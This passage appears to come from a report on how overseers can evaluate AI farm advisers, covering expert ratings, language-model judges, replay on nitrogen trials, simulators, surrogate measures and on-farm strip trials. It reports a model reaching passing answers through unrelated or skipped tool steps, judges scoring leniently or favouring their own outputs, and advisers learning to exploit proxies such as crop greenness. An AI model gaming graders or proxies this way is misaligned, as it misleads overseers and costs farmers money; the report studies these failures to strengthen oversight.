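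Experts seem to agree about doses. Digital Green's reviewers agreed on quantities more than 90% of the time, and less often on matters such as timing or whether to use organic methods. But experts can agree and still rate advice highly because it sounds right. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an analysis of rice yields from 28 fields on one Japanese farm. The model wrote recommendations for the farmer, then revised them ten times, analysing the data further before each revision. Twelve crop scientists scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, in random order and without knowing which version they were reading. The average score rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 for the fourth, then fell to 2.64 for the last.

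Much of the early improvement came from adding numbers. The first version recommended shallow flooding in hot periods, while the fourth gave exact temperatures and water depths. The scientists liked this, but nobody tested whether the numbers were right, and the dataset contained only 66 field-seasons. They also gave the later versions higher marks for considering costs, although the data included no costs.

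Agronomists may also overlook what a farmer can afford. In a survey of more than 800 users of the AIEP services, half of those who hadn't acted on the advice said it was because they lacked money or the recommended inputs.

### Acceptable answers from unreliable steps

*AgriGym* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both the answers models gave and how they reached them. It used 8,188 real plant-health enquiries, each with photographs and an expert's reply. A model could take up to five steps, such as zooming in on a leaf or searching a database, and the last step was its recommendation. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then graded the answer out of 4 and the steps out of 6.

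One of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached an adequate answer through inadequate steps in 13.84% of its runs, or about 1,130 enquiries. Sometimes it named the right disease without examining the photograph or looking anything up, and sometimes it used tools unrelated to its conclusion. A model that works this way may be guessing the most common disease. That guess will often be correct in a test but wrong for a farmer dealing with an unusual disease.

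Some passing answers were not good advice. Someone asked about a hazelnut tree, several decades old, whose limbs were dying. The model correctly diagnosed Eastern filbert blight and recommended pruning and fungicide, but the expert replied that chemical treatment generally isn't recommended for a mature tree with so much damage. The answer scored 3 out of 4, which counted as adequate. An overseer should fail it, because the owner would have paid for a treatment that the expert advised against. Grading the diagnosis and the treatment separately would prevent this, and so would failing any reply that contains a harmful or wasteful instruction.

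To check the grading, two agricultural experts independently scored 40 of the runs. Their rankings correlated at 0.92 for answers and 0.88 for steps, while one expert's rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.90 and 0.82. The team picked runs from across the range of scores, which makes agreement easier than it would be among replies of similar quality.

### Using one language model to grade another

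Overseers use a *language-model judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers, mainly because it is cheap. Luo and colleagues put the cost of grading all 8,188 runs at $90 to $120, a little over a cent each. At that price, an overseer can afford to have a judge grade the 30,000 pesticide replies that no agronomist will read.

Older automatic measures cost even less to run, but most count the words a reply shares with the reference answer. "Spray 0.5 ml per litre" and "spray 5 ml per litre" share nearly every word, but the second is a tenfold overdose. When Collis and colleagues compared several such measures and a language-model judge with their agronomists' ratings, only the judge's scores correlated with the ratings on more than one criterion, and those correlations were low to medium.

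Language models used as judges tend to give higher scores than experts do. Yamaguchi and colleagues also had 14 language models score their 11 versions of the rice advice, and on every criterion the models' scores averaged 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the crop scientists'. The models ranked the versions in a broadly similar order and rated the fifth version best, close to the scientists' choice of the fourth. But they scored the last version above the first (5.18 against 4.78), while the scientists thought the last was much worse. An operator who relied on the models to check whether ten revisions had improved the advice would have released the worse version.

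An overseer therefore has to measure a judge's errors before relying on it. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Pezego-HITL*, did this for a pest adviser in Ghana. Extension officers reviewed 135 of its reports and made substantive changes to 19, mostly to the choice or dose of pesticide. The judge caught 16 of the 19 and wrongly flagged two of the other 116. The paper also gives an accuracy of 91.9% and a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.77, but these counts work out to 96% and 0.84, so its figures are inconsistent. With only 19 bad reports, the judge's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 97%.

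The team then used the judge on 1,240 simulated cases. The judge rated a plain language model as complying with the pesticide rules in 62% of them, the full system in 94%, and its closest rival in 89%. The full system would still beat the plain model if the judge were fairly inaccurate, but its lead over the closest rival might disappear.

An AI judge may also give higher scores to work like its own. Singh and colleagues warn of this bias in their study, where GPT-4o graded how conversational the replies were and versions of GPT-4o had written some of them. A judge with that bias could approve an adviser that a competent agronomist would easily beat. The Ghanaian test is at risk of the same bias because its judge and its default adviser were both OpenAI models.

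Luo and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o had favoured its own runs when grading by having Qwen3-VL-8B regrade both models' runs. GPT-4o stayed ahead in total score, so they saw no sign that it had favoured itself. On the answers alone, GPT-4o had rated the two models almost equal, while Qwen rated its own 0.17 points higher than GPT-4o's. This small difference may only mean that Qwen marks answers more leniently. Neither model compared its own work with a human's, which is where Epoch found the bias. An overseer can test for that bias directly by mixing unlabelled replies from agronomists into the batch and checking whether the judge ranks them as other agronomists do. It also helps to have the judge check facts, such as whether a product is registered for the crop, instead of asking it which reply is better.

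### Replaying advice on finished trials

An overseer can test nitrogen advice against harvests rather than opinions by applying it to past trials. A curve fitted to each trial's yields gives the EONR and the profit at every rate the trial covered. The overseer gives the adviser only the information a farmer would have had on the day of the decision, reads the profit at the recommended rate off the curve, and subtracts the cost of obtaining and applying the recommendation. The overseer repeats this for every site-year.

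For a field that follows soybeans, has an expected yield of 180 bushels an acre and has not yet been fertilised, one rule from the early 1970s recommends 176 pounds of nitrogen an acre (1.2 pounds per expected bushel, minus 40 for the soybeans). A rule based on a late-spring soil test recommends 8 pounds for every part per million of nitrate below 25, so a reading of 12 leads to 104 pounds. If the field is a trial site, its curve of yield against nitrogen shows which of the two amounts would have earned more.

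Ransom and colleagues ran this kind of replay on their 31 tools, using 49 sites in eight states over three seasons. Only 10 of the tools gave recommendations that correlated with the measured EONR, and all 10 correlations were weak. The best tool explained a fifth of the variation between sites. The significance threshold was also a lenient 10%, so about three of the 31 would have passed by chance even if none worked. Yet profit changes so little near the EONR that only Maize-N, a crop simulation, earned noticeably less than the EONR would have.

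So nearly any sensible nitrogen adviser will look profitable in a replay, and that result alone is weak evidence that the adviser is good. A tougher comparison is with the regional rate, a single rate based on past trials for every field in a region with the same crop rotation. This method was among those that came closest to the EONR. An AI adviser that needs soil samples and satellite images has to beat it by more than the cost of those inputs and any extra fertiliser passes. Ransom and colleagues price a second pass at $28.40 a hectare, or about $11.50 an acre, which is what a farmer loses on the last section's example curve by missing the optimum by 29 pounds. Replay can also distinguish equally profitable tools by their environmental costs, which were highest for tools based on expected yield.

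Replay has its own weaknesses. Many trial results are public, so a language model may have been trained on them and may be reproducing the answers. Trials from seasons after its training ended are the safest to use. Holding back a random selection of fields isn't enough, because results from the other fields contain information about that season's weather. Forty-nine sites over three seasons still cover only three seasons of weather. Replay also works only for options that somebody tried, so a nitrogen trial can't show whether the farmer should have sown two weeks earlier.

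### Why a good yield forecast can give bad nitrogen advice

Companies often support an adviser by showing how well its model predicts yield. This is weak evidence for nitrogen advice, because the best rate depends on how much each extra pound adds to the yield, and a model can predict yield nearly correctly at every rate but still get the added yield per pound wrong. For example, the true response could be the curve from the last section, 100 + 1.2N − 0.003N², while a model predicts 104 + 1.04N − 0.0022N².

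| Nitrogen (lb/acre) | True yield (bushels/acre) | Predicted yield | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 104.0 | +4.0 |
| 50 | 152.5 | 150.5 | −2.0 |
| 100 | 190.0 | 186.0 | −4.0 |
| 150 | 212.5 | 210.5 | −2.0 |
| 200 | 220.0 | 224.0 | +4.0 |

The model recommends too high a rate even though its predictions are never off by more than 4 bushels, which most people would consider excellent. Going from 150 to 200 pounds costs $30, the price of 6.7 bushels, and actually adds 7.5 bushels. The model predicts a gain of 13.5, so it keeps recommending more. It puts the best rate at 206 pounds, when the true best rate is 178, and following its advice costs the farmer about $10.80 an acre.

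Real models show the same pattern. *A Systems Modeling Approach to Forecast Corn Economic Optimum Nitrogen Rate* (2018) tested APSIM, a widely used crop simulator, on 16 years of nitrogen trials in central Iowa. At planting time, using 35 years of past weather in place of the coming season's, APSIM explained 77% of the variation in yield across all nitrogen rates, including zero, but about 40% of the variation in yield at the optimum rate. A model gets a good part of the 77% just by predicting that unfertilised maize does badly.

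The simulator's relative error for the EONR was about three times its error for yield. It correctly predicted whether the year's EONR would be above, below or at the site's average in 62% of 31 cases, and it missed the EONR by an average of 38 kilograms per hectare. The measured EONR had a standard deviation of 42 kilograms in continuous maize and 48 after soybeans. If the yearly values were roughly normally distributed, applying the site's long-run average every year would have missed by about 34 to 38 kilograms. So even after researchers had carefully calibrated the simulator to the site, it was no closer than a fixed rate. However, it takes years of trials to learn what that rate should be.

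### Ten seasons in a simulator

Simulators can still test things that replay can't, such as a whole season's plan. In *Agri-SAGE*, Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose the sowing date, fertiliser, irrigation and tillage for maize in Mandya, a dry district in the Indian state of Karnataka. The simulator APSIM then modelled the crop's growth under the district's actual weather for each year from 2015 to 2024. Simulated yields averaged 8,110 kilograms per hectare under the official local recommendations and between 9,002 and 9,262 under the model's plans, depending on which of three prompting methods was used.

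The simulator can test a plan over ten seasons without the long wait for field results. Those seasons include a severe drought in 2019 and a very wet monsoon in 2024. It can also compare two plans on identical soil under identical weather, which is impossible in a real field. If a plan collapses in three of the ten years, that is a good reason to drop it before a farmer loses a crop.

The 11 to 14% gain is much less convincing. After each simulated harvest, the language model was told the yield and how badly the crop had lacked water and nitrogen, and it could then revise its plan for the same season up to four times. In 2019 one version started with standard timing, and the crop suffered from the drought just as it did under the official plan. That version then added mulch, changed the fertiliser and reached 8,168 kilograms. A farmer can't repeat a season, so the fair comparison uses the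 first plan, written before the outcome is known. The team also ran a version without feedback, and an overseer should look at that one.

The scoring also ignored costs. Another plan for 2019 called for spreading 5,000 kilograms of manure per hectare and tilling it in deeply. It beat the official plan by 966 kilograms of grain. At $180 a tonne, the extra grain is worth about $174, which has to pay for the manure, haulage and tillage.

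Counting costs wouldn't solve the deeper problem, which is that searching for the best simulated plan favours plans that the simulator overrates. If five plans would yield the same in a real field, but the simulator's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 500 kilograms (about 6% of the yield), the plan that looks best will appear, on average, about 580 kilograms better than it is. That would be at least half of the gain in Mandya. Repeated revision can make this worse, because feedback steers the model towards whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator leaves out caterpillars, it won't mark down a plan that sows in the worst weeks for them. If it exaggerates how much water manured soil can hold, the model will learn to recommend manure.

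Balasubramaniam and colleagues describe APSIM's predictions as a proxy and field validation as an important next step. Before going to the field, an overseer can run the winning plan through a second simulator built on different equations, which is unlikely to share all the first one's errors. The overseer can also turn the plan into a simple rule. In 2019, the best plan avoided the drought by sowing on 15 May instead of in mid-June. The overseer can use the simulator to test whether sowing in mid-May would have worked well over all ten years, without relying on hindsight about a particular season. A farmer could then test the result on part of a field.

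### What a pass allows

An adviser that passes these tests is ready for a trial, restricted according to how much harm a mistake could do. For pesticides, the adviser should only write drafts for a qualified person to approve. Extension officers do this in the Ghanaian system, and they still had to correct 14% of the reports they reviewed. The officers should keep reviewing until the system has produced tens of thousands of error-free replies, because a few hundred can't rule out a dangerous error rate.

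For nitrogen, the overseer can limit the possible loss in advance by capping how far the adviser may move the regional rate. With a cap of 30 pounds an acre in either direction, adjustments no better than random would cost an average of at most about $12 an acre on the example curve. A trial on 1,000 acres would then put roughly $12,000 at risk, which an operator could promise to refund.

Replay also indicates whether such a trial is worth running. If the adviser beat the regional rate by $12 an acre on past trials, several seasons of strips might confirm the advantage. If the advantage was only $3, no affordable trial will confirm it, and the overseer would do better to ask whether the adviser saves enough nitrogen to justify using it.

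## Choosing early measures that stand in for the final outcome

It takes at least five seasons of trials to confirm that an AI adviser's nitrogen recommendations gain or lose $12 an acre, and by then its maker will probably have replaced the software several times. Most decisions about an adviser therefore rely on proxy measures, which become available in a fairly fixed order. Any of these measures can fail to track profit.

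| Proxy measure | When it arrives | How its link to profit can break |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Minutes | Farmers rate how an answer sounds before they can know whether it works |
| Knowledge of the advice | Days | A farmer can learn the advice perfectly and lack the money to follow it |
| Adoption | Weeks | Farmers can follow bad advice as faithfully as good advice |
| Soil nitrate | Late spring | Rain can wash nitrate away after the test, and warm soil can release more |
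| Canopy greenness | Midsummer | Leaves get hardly any greener once the crop has enough nitrogen, so a surplus barely shows |
| Satellite-estimated yield | Around harvest | Estimates lean towards the average, which shrinks real differences |
| Harvested yield | Autumn | The weight of grain leaves out what the farmer spent to grow it |

Satisfaction, knowledge and adoption are much better at showing that advice has failed than that it has worked. If almost nobody follows a recommendation, it can't have changed many people's profits, so an adoption figure near zero is enough to show failure within a month. An adoption figure of 70% is only weak evidence of success, because people can fully adopt advice that fails, as Wu did with the sesame recipe.

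Leaf greenness is better as a warning of nitrogen shortage than as proof of success, and even the warning can be false, because drought or a lack of sulphur also turns leaves pale. Agronomists often check for this by giving one strip of the field plenty of nitrogen and comparing the rest with it, since drought affects both.

Even one season's profit is a proxy if the farmer cares about several years. Nitrogen left in the soil can feed the next crop, so part of a surplus may not be wasted. The amount left varies a lot. After the 2025 season, Iowa State University Extension sampled 34 fields and found less than 20 pounds an acre in 60% of them and more than 70 pounds in 5%.

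### A soil test that gives a probability

Most soil tests come with a cut-off above which the grower applies nothing. Iowa State University Extension's online calculator, *Late Spring Nitrate Test*, has replaced the cut-off with a probability. A grower samples the top foot of soil in late spring, then enters the nitrate reading in parts per million and the yield loss they would accept by applying no more nitrogen. The calculator gives the probability that more nitrogen would raise the yield by more than that amount, along with a likely range for how much nitrogen the field needs. The estimates come from 136 measurements in 62 farm trials between 2023 and 2025.

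In those trials, yields fell sharply when the reading was below 10, and fields with a reading above 20 needed almost no extra nitrogen. The soil-test rule in the last section (8 pounds for every part per million below 25) would still recommend 40 pounds at a reading of 20, which would cost $24 an acre. So the same reading can lead to different advice, depending on which trials researchers used to interpret it.

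To use the calculator, a grower has to enter an acceptable loss. Forty pounds of nitrogen and an extra pass across the field cost about $35.50, the price of 8 bushels, so 8 is a reasonable number. Applying the nitrogen can still pay when the probability is below 50%. If 40% of such fields gain 30 bushels and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 12 bushels, which is more than the 8-bushel cost, even though the nitrogen will probably be wasted on any one field.

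An overseer can check a probability against results. If the calculator gives each of 50 fields a 70% chance of responding to extra nitrogen, and each field has strips with and without it, about 35 fields should respond. Chance alone could produce anything from 29 to 41, and the weather the fields share that season widens the range. A calculator built on three seasons could easily be wrong about a fourth.

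The nitrate reading also misses factors that affect how much nitrogen the crop needs. According to Iowa State University Extension's *Late spring nitrate test in 2026*, later planting and a drier May both reduce the need substantially. Adding more measurements may not help much, though. In *Soil-nitrogen, potentially mineralizable-nitrogen, and field condition information marginally improves corn nitrogen management*, Clark, Fernández and colleagues combined nitrate tests at 49 sites with a measure of the nitrogen that soil microbes could still release, and found that the added information improved nitrogen management only marginally.

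### When early measures can replace the final outcome

Let Y be the final outcome, S the early measures, X the facts about a farm before the season began (such as its soil and region), and T whether the farm got the advice. The early measures can replace the final outcome in a trial if

E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X]

where E[Y | …] means the average of Y among farms with the given values. In words, take farms that started out alike and have the same early measures. If the ones that got the advice earn the same on average as the ones that didn't, the early measures have captured everything the advice does to profit.

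The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition of this kind for medical trials in 1989. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, explain that Prentice's practical criterion used only S and that later researchers added X. They illustrate the risk with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which won accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, although two large trials had conflicting results on whether patients did better.

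The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang used the condition to build the *surrogate index*. The overseer first uses data from past seasons to fit a model that predicts a farm's profit from its early measures. The overseer then applies the model to every farm in the new trial and compares the average prediction for farms that got the advice with the average for farms that didn't. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method also requires comparability, meaning that the early measures must relate to profit in the new trial as they did in the old data.

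Nitrogen advice can easily violate the main condition. Suppose all farmers without the advice apply 178 pounds, the best rate for average soil on the example curve. Some have richer soil, which supplies the equivalent of another 30 pounds. Their fields are slightly greener in July and yield 219.8 bushels instead of 218.5. The extra 1.3 bushels are worth $5.85, so a model fitted to these farms will predict higher profits from greener fields.

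Now an adviser tells a farmer with average soil to apply 208 pounds. The field turns as green as the rich ones and yields the same 219.8 bushels, so the surrogate index shows a gain of $5.85. But the farmer spent $18 on the extra nitrogen and is $12.15 worse off. The condition fails because the $18 affects profit without affecting the canopy, so two equally green fields earn different profits depending on whether the farmer got the advice.

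dos Santos and Parast (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers*, use a common score for surrogates, the proportion of the treatment effect that they explain. It equals one minus the effect that remains among farms with the same proxy value, divided by the total effect. Researchers often call a surrogate strong if it scores above 0.5 or 0.75. Greenness scores 1 − 18/12.15, or about −0.5, because it gets the direction wrong. dos Santos and Parast also warn that a surrogate can be strong at some times and weak at others. Yields after a farmer stops ploughing are an example, since in the Michigan study the early years could point the wrong way.

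In the nitrogen example, the overseer can fix the problem by adding the fertiliser bill to the early measures. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, tests this kind of addition in a simulation of online advertising. The index understated the advert's effect by about 64% when its signals missed one of the ways the advert worked. Adding a signal that captured half of the missing effect reduced the error to about 32%, and adding one that captured all of it nearly eliminated the error.

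An index that includes every route from advice to profit can still be wrong, because something else may affect both the proxy and the outcome. In a farming version of Chen's example, greenness is the sum of what the soil and the advice contribute, and yield is greenness plus the soil's contribution again. Without advice, a field whose soil contributes 10 has a greenness of 10 and a yield of 20, so in past records each point of greenness goes with two of yield. Advice that adds one point of greenness raises the yield from 20 to 21, but the index predicts 22. The index predicts twice the real gain, even though the advice works entirely through greenness, because rich soil also made the greener fields in the old records more productive in other ways.

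### Satellite yields shrink the effect

Unlike soil nitrate or July greenness, a satellite yield estimate is a result of the harvest, not one of its causes. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) shows that treating such a measure as a surrogate makes effects look smaller than they are.

Suppose true yields vary between fields with a standard deviation of 20 bushels, and satellite readings add an error of the same size. If a field's reading is 10 bushels above average, the best guess is that its yield is 5 above average, because half of the variation in readings is error. Halving the difference makes sense when predicting one field's yield. But if advice raises every yield by 6 bushels, it raises every reading by 6 and every prediction by only 3, so an evaluator who compares average predictions will report half the true gain.

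Rambachan and colleagues reverse the calculation. They use the trial to measure how much the advice changed the readings, and a separate set of fields with known yields to measure how much the readings change with each extra bushel. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 6 bushels. When they reanalysed a trial that paid Indian farmers not to burn crop residue, their results suggested that the usual method had understated the programme's effect by 47%. About half of the papers in leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024 that used satellite data or similar measures for outcomes relied on that method.

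The correction assumes that a given yield produces the same satellite readings in the trial as in the separate fields. This assumption would fail if nobody in the separate fields got the advice and farmers in the trial followed it by adding nitrogen that made leaves greener without adding grain. The satellite readings would then indicate a yield gain that hadn't happened.

### Correcting a proxy with a random sample of harvests

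With *prediction-powered inference*, the overseer doesn't have to assume that the proxy is right. The overseer measures the final outcome on a random sample of farms and uses it to correct the proxy's error:

corrected effect = measured effect in the sample + λ × (predicted effect on all farms − predicted effect in the sample)

Suppose a trial has 1,000 farms, half of which got the advice. The surrogate index predicts that the advice gained $6 an acre. The overseer draws 200 farms at random, weighs their grain and collects their fertiliser receipts. Among those 200, the index predicts a gain of $8, but the measured result is a loss of $10, so the index was $18 too high. By chance, the predicted gain is also $2 higher in the sample than across the whole trial. With λ set to 1, the corrected estimate is −10 + (6 − 8), a loss of $12 an acre.

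This works even with a bad proxy, because the proxy's typical error appears in both predictions and cancels out. The number λ sets how much weight the predictions get. In PPI++, the version Chen recommends, the analyst picks the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a useless proxy gets a weight near zero. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) also uses the sampled outcomes to refit the predictions first. For example, if a satellite model had used only images, an overseer could adjust it for soil type.

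PPI++ improves precision modestly. In Chen's simulations with a valid surrogate and known outcomes for 20% of participants, it reduced errors by a factor of about 1.4 compared with analyzing those participants alone, which is like doubling the number of measured outcomes. The surrogate index reduced errors by a factor of 2.9, but only because its assumption held in these simulations.

On farms, prediction-powered inference also saves money more than time. Online companies enrol people continuously, so by the time of a review the earliest participants have final results. But maize fields in one district all ripen within a few weeks, so the overseer still has to wait until harvest for results from the random sample, and saves the cost of visiting the other 800 farms. In July the overseer can only use a surrogate index fitted to earlier seasons, which is risky. In one of Chen's simulations,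 the outcome depended on the surrogate 40% more strongly than in the historical data, and the index's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 31% of the time.

### Violations that a test will usually miss

An overseer might hope to test whether a proxy is valid and use the surrogate index only if the proxy passes. An obvious test compares the index with the PPI++ estimate, since the two should agree if the index's assumptions hold. Chen tried this on simulated experiments with 10,000 participants, 20% of whom had known outcomes, and varied how much of the treatment's effect bypassed the surrogate.

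When none of the effect bypassed the surrogate, the index's 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time, as they should. When 20% of the effect bypassed it, this share, called coverage, fell to 68%, but the test detected a problem in only about 14% of datasets. At 40%, coverage was 2%. PPI++'s coverage stayed close to 95% throughout.

Chen defined a danger zone in which interval coverage is below 90% but the test detects the violation less than half the time. With 10,000 participants, the zone covered cases where about 9% to 37% of the effect bypassed the surrogate. With 100,000, the range was 3% to 16%. More data makes the test more sensitive but also narrows the intervals, so a smaller bias can make them miss the true effect. Farm trials are much smaller, and with 1,000 participants the test had almost no chance of detecting a 20% violation.

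Two real experiments had the same problem. One, the Hillstrom dataset, covers 64,000 customers of a retailer, two-thirds of whom got a marketing email. Chen used website visits as the surrogate for purchases. The emails brought in more visitors, but they also raised the share of visitors who bought something from 5.4% to 6.4%, which visits couldn't capture. Chen hid a random 80% of the purchase records 500 times and tried to recover the full-data result each time. The surrogate index understated the effect by 25%, and its intervals contained the full-data result 7% of the time. The test flagged a problem in 11% of the runs. An evaluation based on adoption would likewise understate the effect of an adviser that persuades more farmers to apply nitrogen and also gets them to apply it at a better time.

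The Criteo advertising experiment, with nearly 14 million participants, had a similar flaw. The index understated the effect by 49%, and the test detected the problem every time at that scale. In random subsets of 300,000 people, the index's intervals never contained the full-data result, but the test detected the problem in about a fifth of cases.

PPI++ had trouble too when outcomes were rare. In Criteo subsets of 30,000 people, only a handful of the control group's known outcomes were purchases, and coverage fell to 85%. An overseer who wants to know whether advice causes crop failures would face the same difficulty, because a random sample of 200 farms may not include any.

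### When only the earliest seasons have results

Prediction-powered inference requires the farms with known outcomes to be a random sample of all the farms. An overseer who reviews an adviser before the latest harvest has results only from earlier seasons, and those aren't a random sample.

Suppose an adviser persuades farmers to apply 215 pounds instead of 185, and the best rate each year matches Iowa's averages of 196 pounds in 2023, 224 in 2024 and 171 in 2025. On the example's curve, the advice loses $3.24 an acre in 2023, gains $19.44 in 2024 and loses $23.49 in 2025. In July 2025 the overseer has profits for only the first two years, which show an average gain of $8.10 an acre. Over all three years, the advice loses an average of $2.43 an acre per year. Measuring more farms from 2023 and 2024 would only make the overseer more certain of the wrong answer, and greenness readings from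 2025 wouldn't show the surplus.

Chen also simulated this, with an effect that grew over the enrolment period and final results for only the earliest 20% of participants. PPI++ underestimated the effect by about a third, and its coverage fell to 57%. When the final results came from a random 20% of the same participants instead, coverage was 95%.

The problem is easier to fix if the mix of farms changes but the effect on each kind of farm stays the same. For instance, if early users have larger farms, the overseer can give small farms more weight. In a simulation of that situation, the estimate from the earliest participants alone was 47% too low, while the PPI++ estimate was 5% too low. Weather is harder to adjust for because the earlier seasons may not include anything like the current one. Iowa State University Extension's *Low soil nitrate entering crop year 2025* reports that optimum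 rates can vary by more than 100% between fields and years. The July result is therefore best reported as the effect in 2023 and 2024. After harvest, the overseer can add data from a random sample of the 2025 farms.

### Why early results work better online

People who run online experiments are much less worried about proxies. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed how to predict long-term effects from short tests. Most agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short run and the long run. They also thought it was hard to find a better proxy than the simplest one, an early reading of the measure the company wants to improve in the long term.

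The best evidence for using early measures comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions after 14 days with conclusions after 63 days for 1,098 variants of Netflix's recommendation software. The conclusions matched about 95% of the time, and no variant that looked better at 14 days turned out to be significantly harmful.

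The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. After 63 days, 79% of the variants showed no significant effect, so someone who called every test inconclusive would have been right 79% of the time. Among the variants that the 63-day results favoured, the early results found only 65%, and about a fifth of the early approvals would not have passed at 63 days. (The paper's figures also don't quite fit together. It reports no significant effect for 86.5% of the early results, so the two must have disagreed at least 7.5% of the time.)

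Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good changes is acceptable because short tests leave room for more of them. Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up the loss, and shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. A maize grower gets no such benefit, because deciding in July doesn't free the field for another trial that year.

Farming also has no partial outcome to measure early. A maize field in June has produced no grain, whereas the first 14 days of viewing are part of the 63-day average that Netflix wants to predict. Online companies also have many finished experiments to learn from. Large platforms run at least 10,000 a year, and Hartog and colleagues used 196 from the delivery company DoorDash to learn how early effects relate to later ones. Iowa had 420 nitrogen trials in 2025, but they all shared one season's weather,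 so researchers can learn little from them about how a July reading relates to profit in a dry year.

The experts named some cases in which reversals are more common, and several resemble farm advice. When Facebook turned off some of the rules that kept low-quality posts out of one group's feeds, that group was more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. A herbicide that works well until weeds become resistant follows the same pattern. Raising prices or pushing a game's players to spend more can also increase revenue at first but lose customers later.

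Nitrogen advice can increase crop greenness and yield while reducing profit, even without a delayed effect, because neither measure accounts for the cost of fertiliser. Reversals between early measures and final outcomes may be rare at Netflix partly because there is no comparable cost to subtract.

Chen's findings and the experts' experience conflict less than they seem to, because Chen mostly asks whether an estimate is the right size, while the experts mostly ask whether it leads to the right decision. In Chen's simulation of 200 small experiments, using the surrogate index to decide which changes to launch lost 40% of the possible gain. PPI++ lost 74% because it was so conservative that many good changes weren't launched. But when effects reversed in 10% of the experiments, using the index led to about 3 harmful launches per 200 experiments instead of 0.2. An overseer can therefore use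 a proxy to decide which versions of an adviser to test in the field, but shouldn't use it to tell farmers how much money the advice will make them.

### Choosing, checking and retiring a proxy

An overseer should start by listing every way in which the advice could change the final outcome. Nitrogen advice, for example, changes the yield, the fertiliser bill and the number of passes across the field. The overseer will know the costs by early summer, so only the grain revenue needs a forecast. A sensible early measure is therefore the forecast revenue minus the actual costs. The forecast has to predict how yield responds to nitrogen, since a model can predict yields well and still get that response wrong.

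The next step is to test the proxy on finished trials. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix tested a new proxy on 123 past experiments before adopting it, comparing the long-term gains from decisions based on the old and new measures. For nitrogen, the overseer can check in how many site-years the proxy would have picked whichever of two rates earned more. The seasons used for this test have to be left out entirely when building the proxy, for the same reason as in replay.

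The workshop experts complained that companies stop obviously bad experiments early, so they have little evidence on how proxies behave when a change is harmful. Agronomy has an advantage here because nitrogen trials deliberately include rates that are far too low and far too high, and researchers follow all of them to harvest.

A proxy that works well on average can still fail on certain farms. *PROXIMA* (2026) presents a method for scoring an existing proxy and finding the groups of users for whom it fails. Farms with sandy soil are an obvious group to check, because rain washes nitrate out of sandy soil faster and a spring nitrate reading soon goes out of date.

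Once the proxy is in use, the overseer should measure actual profit on a random sample of farms every season. Checking a proxy for a serious error takes less work than measuring the effect of the advice. If the differences between paired strips have a standard deviation of 10 bushels, or $45, detecting an $18 error like the one in the greenness example takes about 49 pairs, while detecting a $12.15 loss takes 108. The checks still need to cover several seasons, because a proxy that works in a wet year can fail in a dry one.

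The overseer also needs to watch how developers use the proxy. One workshop participant described how engagement at seven days can predict engagement at 60 days until a team raises the seven-day figure by sending a notification every seven days. Similarly, if developers reward an adviser for greener fields, it will learn to recommend more nitrogen, and the proxy's accuracy on older advice will no longer be good evidence of its accuracy on new advice.

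Finally, the overseer should decide in advance when to stop trusting the proxy. Reasons could include a change in prices, crop varieties or ploughing, or two consecutive seasons in which measured profits fall well short of the forecast. Soil nitrate tests have already been revised in this way. *New research refines the critical threshold for corn nitrogen decisions in Minnesota* (Souza and Fernandez, 2025) announced a new cut-off for the state, which the University of Minnesota says came from 34 field trials. Penn State Extension's *Pre-sidedress Soil Nitrate Test for Corn* (2024) replaced an older version because farmers now grow more cover crops, plough less and harvest more maize. The new version applies only to fields manured in at least two of the previous five years.

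Penn State Extension calibrated the new test on 47 site-years of experiments run from 2012 to 2022. An overseer who waits for a proxy to fail before collecting data for its replacement could go a decade without a reliable proxy.

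## Running trials inside farmers' fields

To check advice against actual profit, an overseer needs harvests from fields where someone tried the advice and an alternative side by side. Two neighbouring strips share a farmer, a season and nearly the same soil, so comparing them is about as close as anyone gets to seeing what would have happened without the advice. Modern machinery has made such trials cheap. A researcher draws a map of nitrogen rates, the spreader follows it by GPS, and a yield monitor in the harvester records the yield every few metres. The machine operator "just drives", as Li, Mieno and Bullock (2022) put it in *The Economic Performances of Different Trial Designs in On-Farm Precision Experimentation*.

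### What to compare

An adviser is a way of choosing rates, and it may choose 150 pounds of nitrogen per acre for one field and 200 for the next. A trial in one field can therefore compare two rates, but it takes trials in many fields to compare two ways of choosing them. In each field, the overseer should write down the adviser's rate and software version before anyone spreads fertiliser, then give some strips that rate and others the rate the farmer would have used. Where the two rates are within a few pounds of each other, the strips aren't worth the trouble. (Those fields still count in the average, as fields where the advice made no difference.)

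The farmer's usual rate is the right comparison for deciding whether that farmer gains, but it may be very easy to improve on. On the example curve, where the best rate is 178 pounds, a farmer who applies 240 loses about $52 an acre, and any recommendation between 116 and 240 pounds would do better.

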